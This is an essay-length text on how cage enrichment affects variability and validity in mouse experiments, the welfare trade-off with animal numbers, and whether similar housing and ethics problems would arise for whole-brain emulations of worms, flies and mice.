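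In *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice*, the relative variability of most measures rose between adolescence and adulthood, whatever enrichment the mice had. An experimenter who compared young mice from bare cages with older ones from furnished cages could therefore mistake an effect of age for an effect of housing.

### Traits that became more variable

The strongest evidence that enrichment can make mice differ from one another comes from researchers who were looking for that effect. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, were studying how genetically identical animals become individuals. They thought that a mouse that happened to explore a little more would have different experiences, which would change its brain and lead it to explore still more,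 so that small early differences would grow.

Researchers housed 40 female mice of one inbred strain together in a 2.2-square-metre enclosure with four compartments joined by tunnels. Another 40 lived in standard cages, five to a cage. After 105 days, they compared the groups on 28 measures.

Enriched mice varied more in how they explored an open arena, how long they investigated objects, how thick their motor cortex was and how many newborn cells survived in their hippocampus. They also varied more in their first attempts to stay on a rotating rod, but this difference gradually disappeared with practice. Their body weight, brain weight, hippocampus volume, blood sugar, cholesterol and stress hormone levels varied no more than the other group's.

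These results are compatible with the trial by Wolfer and colleagues. Körholz and colleagues kept their mice in an enclosure far larger than an ordinary enriched cage and for more than twice as long. Forty animals sharing that space have more opportunity to live differently from one another than a few mice with a cardboard house. All the enriched mice also lived in a single enclosure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of enrichment from any peculiarity of that colony.

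The extra variation would not always require many more animals. The average number of new neurons rose along with the spread, so the spread relative to the average may have grown much less, and an experimenter looking for a given percentage change might need few extra mice. This reasoning does not apply to the motor cortex, whose average thickness did not change. A laboratory that studies exploration or the growth of new neurons should therefore estimate variation from mice in its own housing before it fixes a sample size. This matters less for a laboratory that studies cholesterol.

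### Fighting among males

Enrichment can cause the loss of animals more directly if it leads males to fight. *Environmental enrichment and mouse models* (Bayne, 2018) describes contradictory findings. Nesting material made from corn husks reduced wounds in one line of BALB/c mice, and strips of tissue reduced aggression in young BALB/c males. Wood wool did not reduce fighting in BALB/c or C57BL/6J mice, and it increased fighting in males of another strain. Shelters made some strains more aggressive but not others.

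Injured animals and stressed subordinates add variation, and researchers may have to remove them. In the four-site trial by Mallien and colleagues, one severe fight reduced the number of group-housed males at one laboratory from 20 to 16. The cages there had no rigid shelters, so males can fight seriously even without a shelter to defend.

There are ways to reduce the risk. *Effects of more natural housing conditions on the muscular and skeletal characteristics* suggests spreading different items around the cage or using larger enclosures. In the mate-choice experiment by Anandarajan and colleagues, each male lived with a female whose ovaries had been removed, which gave him company without fights or pups. The females were surplus from another laboratory. If a laboratory had to breed them specially, it would use two mice for every one that provided data.

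Wolfer, Bailoo and Körholz all used only females, so the experiments designed to measure variation give limited guidance on males. Baumans and André included males and found no general increase in variation. The wider literature on enrichment is biased towards males, and the benefits may differ between the sexes. Herselman, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Sex‐dependent effects of environmental enrichment on mood‐related behaviors*, found that enriched females showed more anxiety-like behaviour, whereas Wolfer and colleagues found the opposite.

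### Inconsistent items and poor reports

To repeat an experiment in enriched cages, a laboratory has to know what was in them. *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* describes "enrichment" as an umbrella term with no agreed content. Of the 36 studies in *Environmental enrichment as an intervention to prevent behavioral and neurobiological consequences*, 11 provided no running wheel. Exercise and objects both increase the growth of new neurons, but through different pathways in the brain, so two "enriched" groups may differ in important ways. Kentner and colleagues found reporting so incomplete that they drew up a standard table for authors to fill in.

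Differences of this kind may explain some conflicting results. André and colleagues mention later researchers who failed to reproduce the finding that enrichment slows tumour growth, and who suspected that other features of the environment were acting with or against the enrichment.

The choice of enrichment material may also matter. De Jesús, Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare Assessment of Female BALB/c Mice Housed with Different Environmental Enrichment Materials*, gave seven groups of mice different combinations of egg carton, cardboard rolls and brown paper, and gave an eighth group none. Mice with all three materials, or with rolls and paper, seemed less anxious on a raised maze. Mice with rolls and egg carton had higher levels of a liver enzyme than the other groups, above the normal range for the strain.

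De Jesús and colleagues suggest that this combination caused mild stress. But each group had two cages of five mice, and the behavioural tests used only one cage per group. Fighting or an infection in a single cage could have produced any of these differences. The experiment gives more reason to test an enrichment programme in many cages than to avoid egg cartons.

Bare cages have the same problem to a lesser degree. *What must not be named* points out that laboratories with strict husbandry rules still differ in cage size and material, bedding, diet, water treatment and staff, and that no international standard fixes any of these. Enrichment adds a controlled condition if a laboratory adopts a fixed list of furnishings and reports it, but an uncontrolled one if technicians put in whatever is available.

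### Experiments that need a bare cage

Some furnishings interfere with what an experimenter is trying to measure. Bayne describes a mouse model of allergic asthma in which tissue nests increased the number of inflammatory cells in the lungs. An experimenter unaware of this could misjudge the allergy's severity. A different nesting material may solve the problem.

Other measurements require a bare cage temporarily. André and colleagues removed all enrichment for the 21 hours during which they recorded each mouse's oxygen use. Removing enrichment may itself affect the animal. Damage to the septum, a brain region, makes rodents unusually reactive. In work Bayne cites on rodents with this damage, enriched mice reacted less than mice from bare cages, but became more reactive as soon as researchers moved them to a bare cage.

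Furnishings also hide the animals. Bailoo and colleagues could not tell what a mouse was doing when it was inside a shelter or under nesting material, which happened more often as enrichment increased. They warned that they had probably underestimated some behaviours, such as grooming, which mice often did out of sight. Radio tags, like those used in *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, can locate a hidden mouse but do not show whether it is grooming.

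Researchers also need barren cages to study their effects. Bailoo and colleagues kept 48 of their 192 mice on bedding alone, and Wolfer and colleagues kept 216 that way. Such studies are a reason to keep some animals in barren cages for this purpose, but not to use barren cages for everything else.

### Fewer animals or better-kept ones

Refinement and reduction conflict only if enrichment makes mice more variable, and André and colleagues found no sign that simple enrichment did. For most measures, the evidence suggests that a laboratory can enrich its housing without using more animals.

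For the exceptions, someone has to compare the two harms. Suppose an experiment needs 32 mice in bare cages or 46 in enriched ones, as in the example with 20 per cent more variation. Let p be the harm that the procedures and the killing do to each mouse, and h the additional harm of living in a bare cage. If an enriched cage does no harm, the total harm is

- 32 × (p + h) in bare cages
- 46 × p in enriched cages

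The two experiments do equal harm when h is about 44 per cent of p. If the bare cage harms each mouse more than that, the larger experiment in enriched cages does less harm overall. With 10 per cent more variation, the threshold falls to about 19 per cent. With no extra variation, the enriched experiment does less harm if the bare cage does any harm at all.

Nobody can measure p and h on a common scale, but comparing them shows what the disagreement depends on. A mouse in a mild behavioural study may spend a few minutes in a maze and several months in its cage, so h could easily exceed p. If the procedure causes severe pain, p is large and the case for using fewer mice is stronger. Someone who thinks even painless killing seriously harms a mouse will put p high in every experiment, while someone who thinks only suffering counts will more often prefer the larger group in better cages.

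Adding up harm in this way also ignores how it is distributed among individual mice. A mouse in a bare cage is no better off because 14 others were never bred, and someone who thinks each animal has a claim to decent treatment might reject bare cages even where they reduce total harm. Russell and Burch's argument for reduction does not resolve this, because they praised using fewer animals without asking how it affects those still used.

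### Valid results and justified harm

Würbel has a different argument for better housing. Ethics committees commonly use a harm-benefit analysis, weighing the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefit to science or medicine. In 2017 Würbel argued that the benefit depends on whether the study is scientifically valid. A study that cannot answer its question has no benefit, so it cannot justify any harm, however few animals it uses and however gently the experimenters treat them.

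He and Matthias Eggel later paired the 3Rs with the 3Vs, which are internal, external and construct validity. Construct validity is how well the animals and measurements represent what the scientist wants to study, such as a human disease. A committee can use the 3Rs to reduce the harm of an experiment and the 3Vs to judge whether the experiment is likely to produce knowledge worth having.

On this view, reduction should be measured by the number of mice used per sound result, not per experiment. If an experiment needs 32 mice in bare cages and 46 in enriched cages, the bare cages use more mice per sound result when their findings hold up less than about 70 per cent as often, because 32 is about 70 per cent of 46. Nobody has measured how often findings from either kind of cage hold up. The examples in which better housing shrank or removed an effect show that some findings from bare cages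 do not hold elsewhere, but they were not a random sample of experiments, so they cannot show how many.

The argument from validity can also count against enrichment. If tissue nests distort a model of asthma, construct validity favours removing them. If results from uniform enriched cages and uniform bare cages were equally hard to generalize, a committee that judged housing by validity alone would have to accept both. Würbel recognized this limit in the trial by Wolfer and colleagues.

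### Sound data from a bare cage

Würbel's argument does not apply when a bare cage harms the animals but the experiment still gives the right answer. For example, when Rampon and colleagues trained mice to fear a tone, the conclusion about the mutation was the same in both kinds of housing. Running that test only in standard cages would not make it invalid, but the mice would still live in poor conditions.

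The objection to barren housing has to rest on welfare. In a harm-benefit analysis that takes refinement seriously, the question is whether researchers could have gained the same knowledge with less harm to the animals. If the enriched cage would have given the same answer with the same number of mice, then the bare one added harm and no benefit, and the only reasons to use it are money, space and convenience. The evidence from Wolfer, Bailoo and André suggests that this is usually the case, at least for females and ordinary furnishings.

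A defender of bare cages could reply that better cages cost money that might pay for other research, and that a small harm to mice may be worth accepting to save it. This is a real trade-off that cannot be resolved with statistics. It differs from the traditional defence, which held that bare cages made the data more precise, so that fewer animals were needed. A laboratory that defends bare cages on cost has to say how much harm it accepts for how much saving, and the more it believes the evidence of illness and early death in conventional cages, the more harm it has to justify.

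Nobody knows before an experiment whether its result will be the same in better housing, and a laboratory that uses only bare cages will not find out afterwards. Rampon and colleagues could show that the tone result was sound only because they had also tested enriched mice. At least for that kind of measurement, anyone who defends bare cages by the quality of their data therefore needs evidence from other housing.

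## Brain emulations as research subjects: what exists and what has been proposed

Every experiment described so far used living animals, whose housing somebody had to choose. Some scientists hope to replace many of those animals with whole-brain emulations, whose surroundings somebody would have to program. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, but researchers have built partial models of a worm, a fly and pieces of rodent brain. Philosophers have argued for more than a decade about how to treat more faithful ones.

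### From a brain to a running model

To emulate a brain, researchers first record the activity of as many of the animal's neurons as they can, then kill the animal and preserve its brain chemically. They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

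Programmers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, choose the unknown values so that the model's activity matches the recordings, and run it. To get behaviour from the model, they also have to give it a simulated body and surroundings, which send it signals such as light or touch. The model's output moves the body, which changes the signals the model receives next.

A connectome lacks much of the information required for the equations. It shows how many connections two neurons share, but not how strong those connections are or how chemical messengers alter them. Different combinations of values can also produce similar activity, so a model can match the recordings without working as the brain does.

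Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none.

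Most artificial neural networks are even further from emulation, since their connections come from training on a task and are not copied from a particular brain. A statistical model fitted to recordings is an intermediate case. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it could predict how the same neurons would respond to new films. The network is useful for studying vision, but they did not build it from the mice's wiring.

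Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. They rated the faithfulness of existing models separately, on ten features such as the accuracy of the connections and the ability to learn. No model scored highly on all ten.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986, but there is still no complete emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, combines a model of the neurons with a detailed simulated body. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can crawl but cannot sense anything.

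BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, closes the loop between simulated brain, body and environment. Its makers modelled 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half, and connected them to a body with 96 muscles in a simplified simulation of fluid. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. It moved forward less well when the makers removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, so the network contributes to the movement. But they had adjusted the connections to reproduce recorded activity, so the result does not show that the model's connections match those of a real worm.

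A real worm also learns which smells go with food, searches systematically when food disappears, and has states that resemble sleep. No existing model includes neuropeptides, a large family of chemical messengers that worms rely on heavily. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the connections may differ between worms of the same age and sex.

### Flies with and without bodies

A complete connectome of the adult fruit fly brain has existed since 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to model more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they pass a threshold. The researchers set the strength of all the connections with a single number, which they tuned to match what was known about feeding.

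This model had no body or surroundings. The researchers activated chosen sensory neurons, such as those that detect sugar, and observed which other neurons became active. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments on real flies in 91 per cent of 164 tests. This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, at least in these two well-studied circuits.

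In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, groomed itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon published the code for its brain model, which came from Shiu's earlier paper, but not the new code that linked the brain to the body.

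The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, from Preserving Hope, describes how the brain model is linked to the body. When the fly's leg touches sugar, or dust collects on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain and translates their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". Software that can already produce walking and grooming then moves the body, and the cycle repeats.

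In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into leg movements. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. Preserving Hope points out that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon's write-up called the visual activity on screen "somewhat decorative".

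*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington illustrated this criticism by connecting a network based on the worm's connectome to a fly's body and training the combination to walk. It learned to walk, although no part of its brain came from a fly. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought that a random network might do the same in Eon's system, and Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested using a randomly connected network as a control. Without such a control, a walking body is very weak evidence that the brain model resembles a brain.

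Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the 2025 survey with Zanichelli. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by asking the field to agree on criteria for success.

A newer connectome may remove one of these objections. It maps the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, and was published in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed a fly driven by it in the video game Minecraft. He had built the demonstration with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* ("The fruit-fly Matrix has arrived"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the fly's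 surroundings as a sealed room with glass walls and a grey stone floor. One online commenter felt sorry for a simulated fly that could not smell anything.

Smith had not yet released his code, so it was unclear how much the connectome contributed to the flight. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined similar demonstrations and found that most of those whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. In others, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

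### Pieces of rodent brain

No one has come close to emulating a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece that researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain's volume. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect any foreseeable technology to record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Researchers would therefore have to work out how most of the neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Eon nevertheless said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

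Existing models cover parts of the cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute modelled a column of mouse visual cortex and fed it films, which a separate module converted into the signals the cortex would receive from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. They compared the model's responses to moving stripes with recordings from real mice. The Blue Brain Project built a larger model of rat cortex. Its researchers lacked a connectome, so they inferred connections from where the branches of neurons came close together. They replaced input from the rest of the brain with random noise.

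| Model | What it covers | Body | Inputs | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Worm nervous system | Simulated muscles and body | None from the senses | Nothing the worm can detect |
| BAAIWorm | 136 worm neurons | 96 muscles | An attractive chemical | Simplified fluid |
| Shiu's model | 127,400 fly neurons | None | Sensory neurons that researchers switch on | None |
| Eon's fly | Shiu's model, with a model of the visual system | A detailed fly body with ready-made movements | Sugar, dust and other events | A sandpit with food |
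| Allen Institute | 52,000 mouse neurons in detail, 179,000 in simpler form | None | Films, as signals from the thalamus | None |
| Blue Brain | 4.2 million rat neurons | None | Electrical current that imitates moving whiskers | None |

Only BAAIWorm and Eon's fly have anything resembling housing, and their designers included just what each demonstration needed. The rodent models have far more neurons but no behaviour, so they cannot replace a mouse in a maze or a cage.

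### Virtual laboratory animals

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training who writes on ethics, has considered what would follow if these models became good enough to replace animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which he called a perfect computer copy of an animal the logical endpoint of biological simulation and "the ideal lab animal". He then asked whether an experiment too painful for a living animal might also be too painful for its copy.

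Emulated animals would fit awkwardly into the 3Rs, because a replacement has to be insentient. The better an emulated mouse reproduced a mouse's brain, the harder it would be to assume that it felt nothing. A crude model could safely serve as a replacement, but it could answer few research questions.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should treat an emulation as if it had the mental properties of the animal it copies. If they would not operate on a mouse without an anaesthetic, they should not do the equivalent to an emulated mouse.

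He also suggests virtual painkillers. A drug relieves a mouse's pain by changing how some of its neurons respond, and a programmer could make the same change directly in the model. This could avoid a real drug's effects on other parts of the body. But it would work only if researchers knew which parts of the model produced the suffering, and they could not use it in a study of pain without removing the effect they wanted to measure.

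Sandberg defends the principle as a precaution. If a researcher thinks there is a one in ten chance that an emulated mouse can suffer, the expected harm of a painful procedure is a tenth of the harm it would do to a living mouse, which could still be considerable. If changing a few numbers in the model would prevent that harm, the change is worth making even for someone who thinks the mouse probably feels nothing. Sandberg also worries about habit, because scientists find it convenient to assume that a simulation cannot feel and, once they have decided that something does not matter, they have reasons not to reconsider.

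Applying the principle requires deciding when a model becomes a copy. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg once turned off his office computer and wondered whether he had killed the neural network running on it. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he stepped on, but that a sufficiently complex one might deserve concern. Size alone is a poor guide to which models do. He has expressed concern about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region, because its many connected regions made it more like an organism than some much larger simulated slabs of cortex.

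The distinction between simulation and emulation helps somewhat here. The principle does not cover the diary model, which copies no brain. Eon's fly has a fly's wiring, but it models all its neurons alike and cannot learn. Under a strict reading, the principle would protect it as a fly, while under a looser one it would not be covered until it reproduced more of what happens inside a fly's brain. The choice may matter little for flies, since few laboratories protect living ones, but it would matter for mice.

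Developing emulations would also use animals before it saved any. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports Sandberg's point that making accurate virtual animals will probably require tests on real ones. Scanning kills the animal, and the recordings require many others. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the activity of worm neurons, and the networks could predict about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The group estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead, about two minutes, would require some 8,400 worms. Such predictions are not emulations, but the estimate suggests that accurate models may require many animals.

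### Whether an emulation could feel anything

Most arguments that an emulation could be conscious rest on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another rather than what they are made of. If functionalism is right, a computer that reproduced all the relevant causes and effects in a mouse's brain would have whatever experiences the mouse has. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes an argument of this kind from Tyler Bancroft. Bancroft reasons that neuroscientists generally accept that the brain produces consciousness, that brain cells obey the laws of physics, and that mathematics can describe physical systems to any precision. Bancroft concludes that we must consider the possibility of consciousness in computer simulations of brains.

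Bancroft's premises show that a computer could calculate what a brain does, but not that the calculation would feel like anything, since a computer can also calculate the path of a storm without producing any rain. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept all of his premises and still think that an emulated mouse would feel nothing.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum takes this side. As Chomanski summarises his argument, consciousness might depend on how brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and on the particular hardware that does this. A model that reduces each neuron to a threshold would then leave out these features. Chomanski infers that an emulation would need to copy the brain in much finer detail, below the level of the neuron. If the hardware itself is essential, though, extra detail would not help, because the emulation would still only describe the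 chemical exchanges.

Even if Mandelbaum is right, an emulated mouse might still behave like a mouse. The dispute is about experience, so scientists could accept an emulation's data about movement or memory while disagreeing about whether it could be harmed. They could not settle that disagreement by watching what the emulation did. The digital sphinx shows how little behaviour can reveal, since it walked like a fly with a network derived from a worm.

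People disagree about whether even the present models are conscious. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg calling Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal" and adding that nobody knows what its experience is, but that the company takes the possibility of experience seriously. Mineault writes flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Andregg's company benefits if people believe it has made an animal, and its evidence does not support that description. But none of the evidence can rule out experience without assuming a theory of what experience requires.

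The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on research that aims to create artificial consciousness, because researchers might cause suffering on an enormous scale without noticing it. John Basl, also a philosopher, prefers milder safeguards and points out that such research lacks the kind of oversight that protects living subjects.

### Protecting emulated subjects

Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, asks whether creating emulations would be wrong even if researchers could prevent needless suffering, because he is concerned about vulnerability. One being is extremely vulnerable to another if it needs something only the other can give and the other is free to withhold it. It becomes less vulnerable if others can supply the thing, if it needs the thing less, or if rules limit the other's discretion.

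An emulation would be extremely vulnerable. Sandberg notes that anyone with access to the computer running it could erase it, alter its mental states, or copy it without its knowledge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the person running a simulated world to a god who can cause disasters, adjust a creature's psychology, or return to a saved point and change the past.

To decide whether this makes creating emulations wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets one man, Balthasar, change the child's personality or kill it at any time. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of cruel people. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on how well institutions can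 stop them from abusing such power.

Chomanski doubts that the obvious institutions would be enough to protect emulations. A licensing board could be influenced by people who profit from emulations. Ethics committees already review research on people and animals, but scholars lack workable criteria for judging how well they do it. Sandberg proposes that emulated people should have legal protection or own the hardware they run on, with encryption to keep others out. Chomanski replies that the people enforcing these rules would be no more trustworthy than the people the rules were meant to restrain.

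His own solution for humanlike emulations is competition. They could earn money, pay a protection agency, and switch to another if it served them badly. This assumes that an emulation could leave a computer even if the owner wanted to keep it, but emulations lack that power. The owner might also move an emulation to a place with weaker rules.

Competition would not help an emulated mouse, which could not earn money or sign a contract. Extending animal welfare law might not help either, since the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages, giving them a financial reason to look for abuse. He recognises that they would also profit if abuse continued, and hopes that emulation makers' insurers would keep watch.

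A plaintiff would still have to show that the emulation had been harmed, and Chomanski concedes that it would be extremely hard to tell whether an animal emulation was conscious. Sandberg's principle of analogy could let a court avoid that question by asking whether the same treatment would be unlawful for the living animal. But the emulation would then have only the legal protection given to the animal it copied, so the law that excludes living laboratory mice would exclude emulated ones too.

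## Whether the same problem would arise in virtual environments

An experimenter could give every emulated mouse exactly the same body, room and history, which no laboratory has done with live mice. No published work appears to apply Würbel's two arguments to emulations, so the claim that they also hold for them is an inference from the animal evidence.

The nearest existing argument is about virtual humans, software characters that researchers build to test theories of the mind. *Virtually Impossible* (Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues) argues that results from such characters have weak external validity. The experimenter has to simulate everything about the real world or show that what is missing does not matter. Most simulated worlds offer little beyond vision, and in a survey of 82 roboticists that the paper cites, many saw a large gap between simulators and reality. An emulation would meet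 one of the paper's objections, because its mind would copy the workings of a real brain, but its environment would still be a simplified one.

### A thousand copies of one mouse

Suppose a laboratory scans one mouse, builds a faithful emulation and wants to know whether a drug makes mice bolder. It runs a thousand copies with the drug and a thousand without, all in the same virtual room. If the program has no random element, all the treated copies behave identically, and so do all the untreated ones. The laboratory would then have tested only one mouse, and Würbel's limiting case, in which twenty identical mice are no more informative than one, would be routine.

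Programmers might add randomness, since real synapses are somewhat unreliable. The copies would then differ, and the results would look like data from a thousand animals. If the measured effect varied from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of a thousand copies would have a 95 per cent interval of only ±0.03, but that interval would apply only to the one mouse that was copied, in the one virtual room where the copies were tested.

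To see how little it may say about mice in general, suppose that the drug's average effect is 1, and that its true effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 across scanned animals and 0.8 across rooms. These numbers are invented, because nobody has a mouse emulation to measure. If the two kinds of variation simply add up, an experiment with a animals and r rooms gives an estimate that varies around the average effect with variance

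0.6²/a + 0.8²/r

The number of copies does not appear in the formula. With one animal and one room, the variance is 0.36 + 0.64, so the standard deviation is 1.0, as large as the effect. About 16 per cent of such experiments would show the drug making mice more timid, and the interval of ±0.03 would contain the average effect in only about one experiment in forty.

| Design | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of the wrong direction |
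|---|---|---|
| One animal, one room, any number of copies | 1.00 | 16% |
| Ten animals, one room | 0.82 | 11% |
| One animal, ten rooms | 0.65 | 6% |
| Ten animals, each in all ten rooms | 0.32 | Under 0.1% |

The table ignores randomness within runs and any tendency of a particular mouse to react unusually to a particular room. It also assumes that the ten rooms differ in ways that could affect how the mice respond to the drug. Ten rooms that differ only in their wallpaper might be no more useful than one, just as varying the breeding site made little difference in experiments on real mice.

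A second laboratory that downloaded the same scan and virtual room would get the same result. This would achieve harmonization without the effort that the seven-laboratory trial put into cages, lighting and handling, but the agreement would show only that the files had arrived intact. Virtual fly research already shares its materials in this way. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) credits other groups for the connectome, the brain model, the body and the physics engine. Laboratories that assemble the same parts in the same way should expect matching results, whether or not living flies would behave the same way.

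The emulation software is another source of error shared by all the runs. Someone has to choose how much detail each neuron gets, how long each simulated time step lasts, and how strongly a drop of sugar excites the taste neurons. Eon Systems admits that it set some of the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. If such choices shifted the drug's effect with a standard deviation of 0.5, even the design with ten animals and ten rooms would have an error of 0.59 and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of getting the effect's direction wrong. The remedy would be to repeat the experiment on emulators built by different groups, much as animal researchers repeat a trial in several laboratories.

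### Subjects that become abnormal

Würbel thought barren cages do harm partly by depriving animals in infancy. A sparse virtual room could not do this to an emulation of an adult mouse, but the emulation would inherit any effects a real cage had on the scanned mouse.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as a match with the original, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same standard, a faithful emulation of a mouse with a stereotypy should have the stereotypy, and enriching its virtual environment might come too late to help. A laboratory that wants normal emulations has to scan normal animals, so it would still have to decide how to house those animals.

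The thwarting of ordinary behaviour, another of Würbel's explanations, would carry over more directly. A mouse that digs until it is inside a burrow would get nowhere on a floor programmed as a flat surface. A virtual room can also be much emptier than a real cage, because it has only what someone programmed, while even the barest plastic box has smells, warmth, sawdust and usually a cage-mate. Gizmodo reports a suggestion from Sandberg's 2013 talk that virtual worlds might prove too boring for emulations and need to be improved.

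A crudely simulated body could be as bad as barren housing. Eon Systems lists what its emulated fly lacks, including hunger, satiety, arousal, mating state and most hormonal changes, all of which alter how a living fly responds to the same stimulus. An emulated mouse brain that received no signals from a gut, heart or bladder would be in a condition no living mouse has experienced.

Eon's fly barely learns, so it is largely safe from this kind of harm. Months in an empty or a richly furnished sandpit would leave its connections unchanged. Housing would matter more as emulations became more faithful, because their connections would change with experience and a barren environment could alter them, as barren cages alter rats.

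Errors in the model could produce the same signs. Linssen and Koene point out that software sometimes misses connections when it reconstructs a brain from images, which could erase memories, as amnesia does. If each step of simulated time is too long, neurons can fire in sync when they would not have done so in the original brain. Linssen and Koene also expect that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could suffer from mental disorders unknown in nature. An experimenter who found an emulated mouse running the same loop for hours would not know at first whether the cause was its virtual room, its virtual body, the cage where the original mouse lived, or an error in the emulation.

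### Telling a bad room from a bad model

Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing an emulation by comparing its activity with recordings the modellers held back, and by putting it in a simulated body and comparing its behaviour with the original's. They attribute a mismatch in either test to a gap in the model, such as missing structure or too little data. But a mismatch in behaviour could also come from the simulated surroundings.

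Timing can help to distinguish a faulty emulation from the effects of a barren virtual environment. Linssen and Koene recommend testing an emulated person immediately after the upload, before the new life has changed them. Researchers could start an emulated mouse in a virtual copy of the apparatus in which they had recorded the living animal. If its activity is wrong from the beginning, the cause is probably the model or its connection to the senses. If the activity is right at first and deteriorates over several simulated weeks in a bare room, the room is the more likely cause. This is not conclusive, because a small error in the learning rules could also take weeks to show.

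Researchers can change the room and the model separately. Suppose an emulated mouse in a bare room spends 40 per cent of its time retracing one route. This falls to 30 per cent in a furnished room, 15 per cent in the bare room with a shorter time step, and 5 per cent with both changes. The time step then accounts for 25 percentage points in either room and the furnishings for 10 at either time step, so most of the abnormality came from the software. Linssen and Koene suggest similar comparisons using "surrogate models", versions of the emulation with different settings. They note that false synchrony gradually disappears as the time step shrinks, though halving the step typically doubles the computation.

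Another check is to put living mice in a physical version of the bare room. If they also begin to retrace their steps, the room can explain the behaviour. If only the emulation does, something about the emulation is wrong. Researchers can also look inside the model for activity that healthy brains are known to have. Preserving Hope asked whether Eon's fly had the bump of activity that follows a fly's heading. An emulation that lacked this kind of activity in every room, however well furnished, would probably have a faulty model.

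These checks work best in conditions like those in which researchers recorded the original animal. Several models can fit the same recordings, and Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers will have to stimulate individual neurons in living brains to find out which one is right. A model fitted to a mouse watching films may be reliable for films but not for burrowing, fighting or raising pups. A furnished room with companions would put the emulated brain into more states that nobody had recorded. The model may therefore be least trustworthy in the room that is best for the subject, until researchers have recorded living mice in equally rich surroundings. Large recordings from freely moving animals are still rare.

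### Subjects that serve as their own controls

Emulation would also remove one of the main reasons for keeping conditions uniform, which is to make treated and untreated animals as alike as possible. An experimenter could save the complete state of an emulated mouse and its room, then run the emulation from that state once with the drug and once without.

This is the randomized block design that Voelkl and colleagues recommend, with perfectly matched blocks. In the formula for a single laboratory's estimate, τ² + 2s²/n, this design removes most of the second term, which comes from differences among the animals, and leaves only randomness from run to run. Varying the rooms would then reduce precision very little, whereas much of the argument for standardizing living animals depends on that loss of precision.

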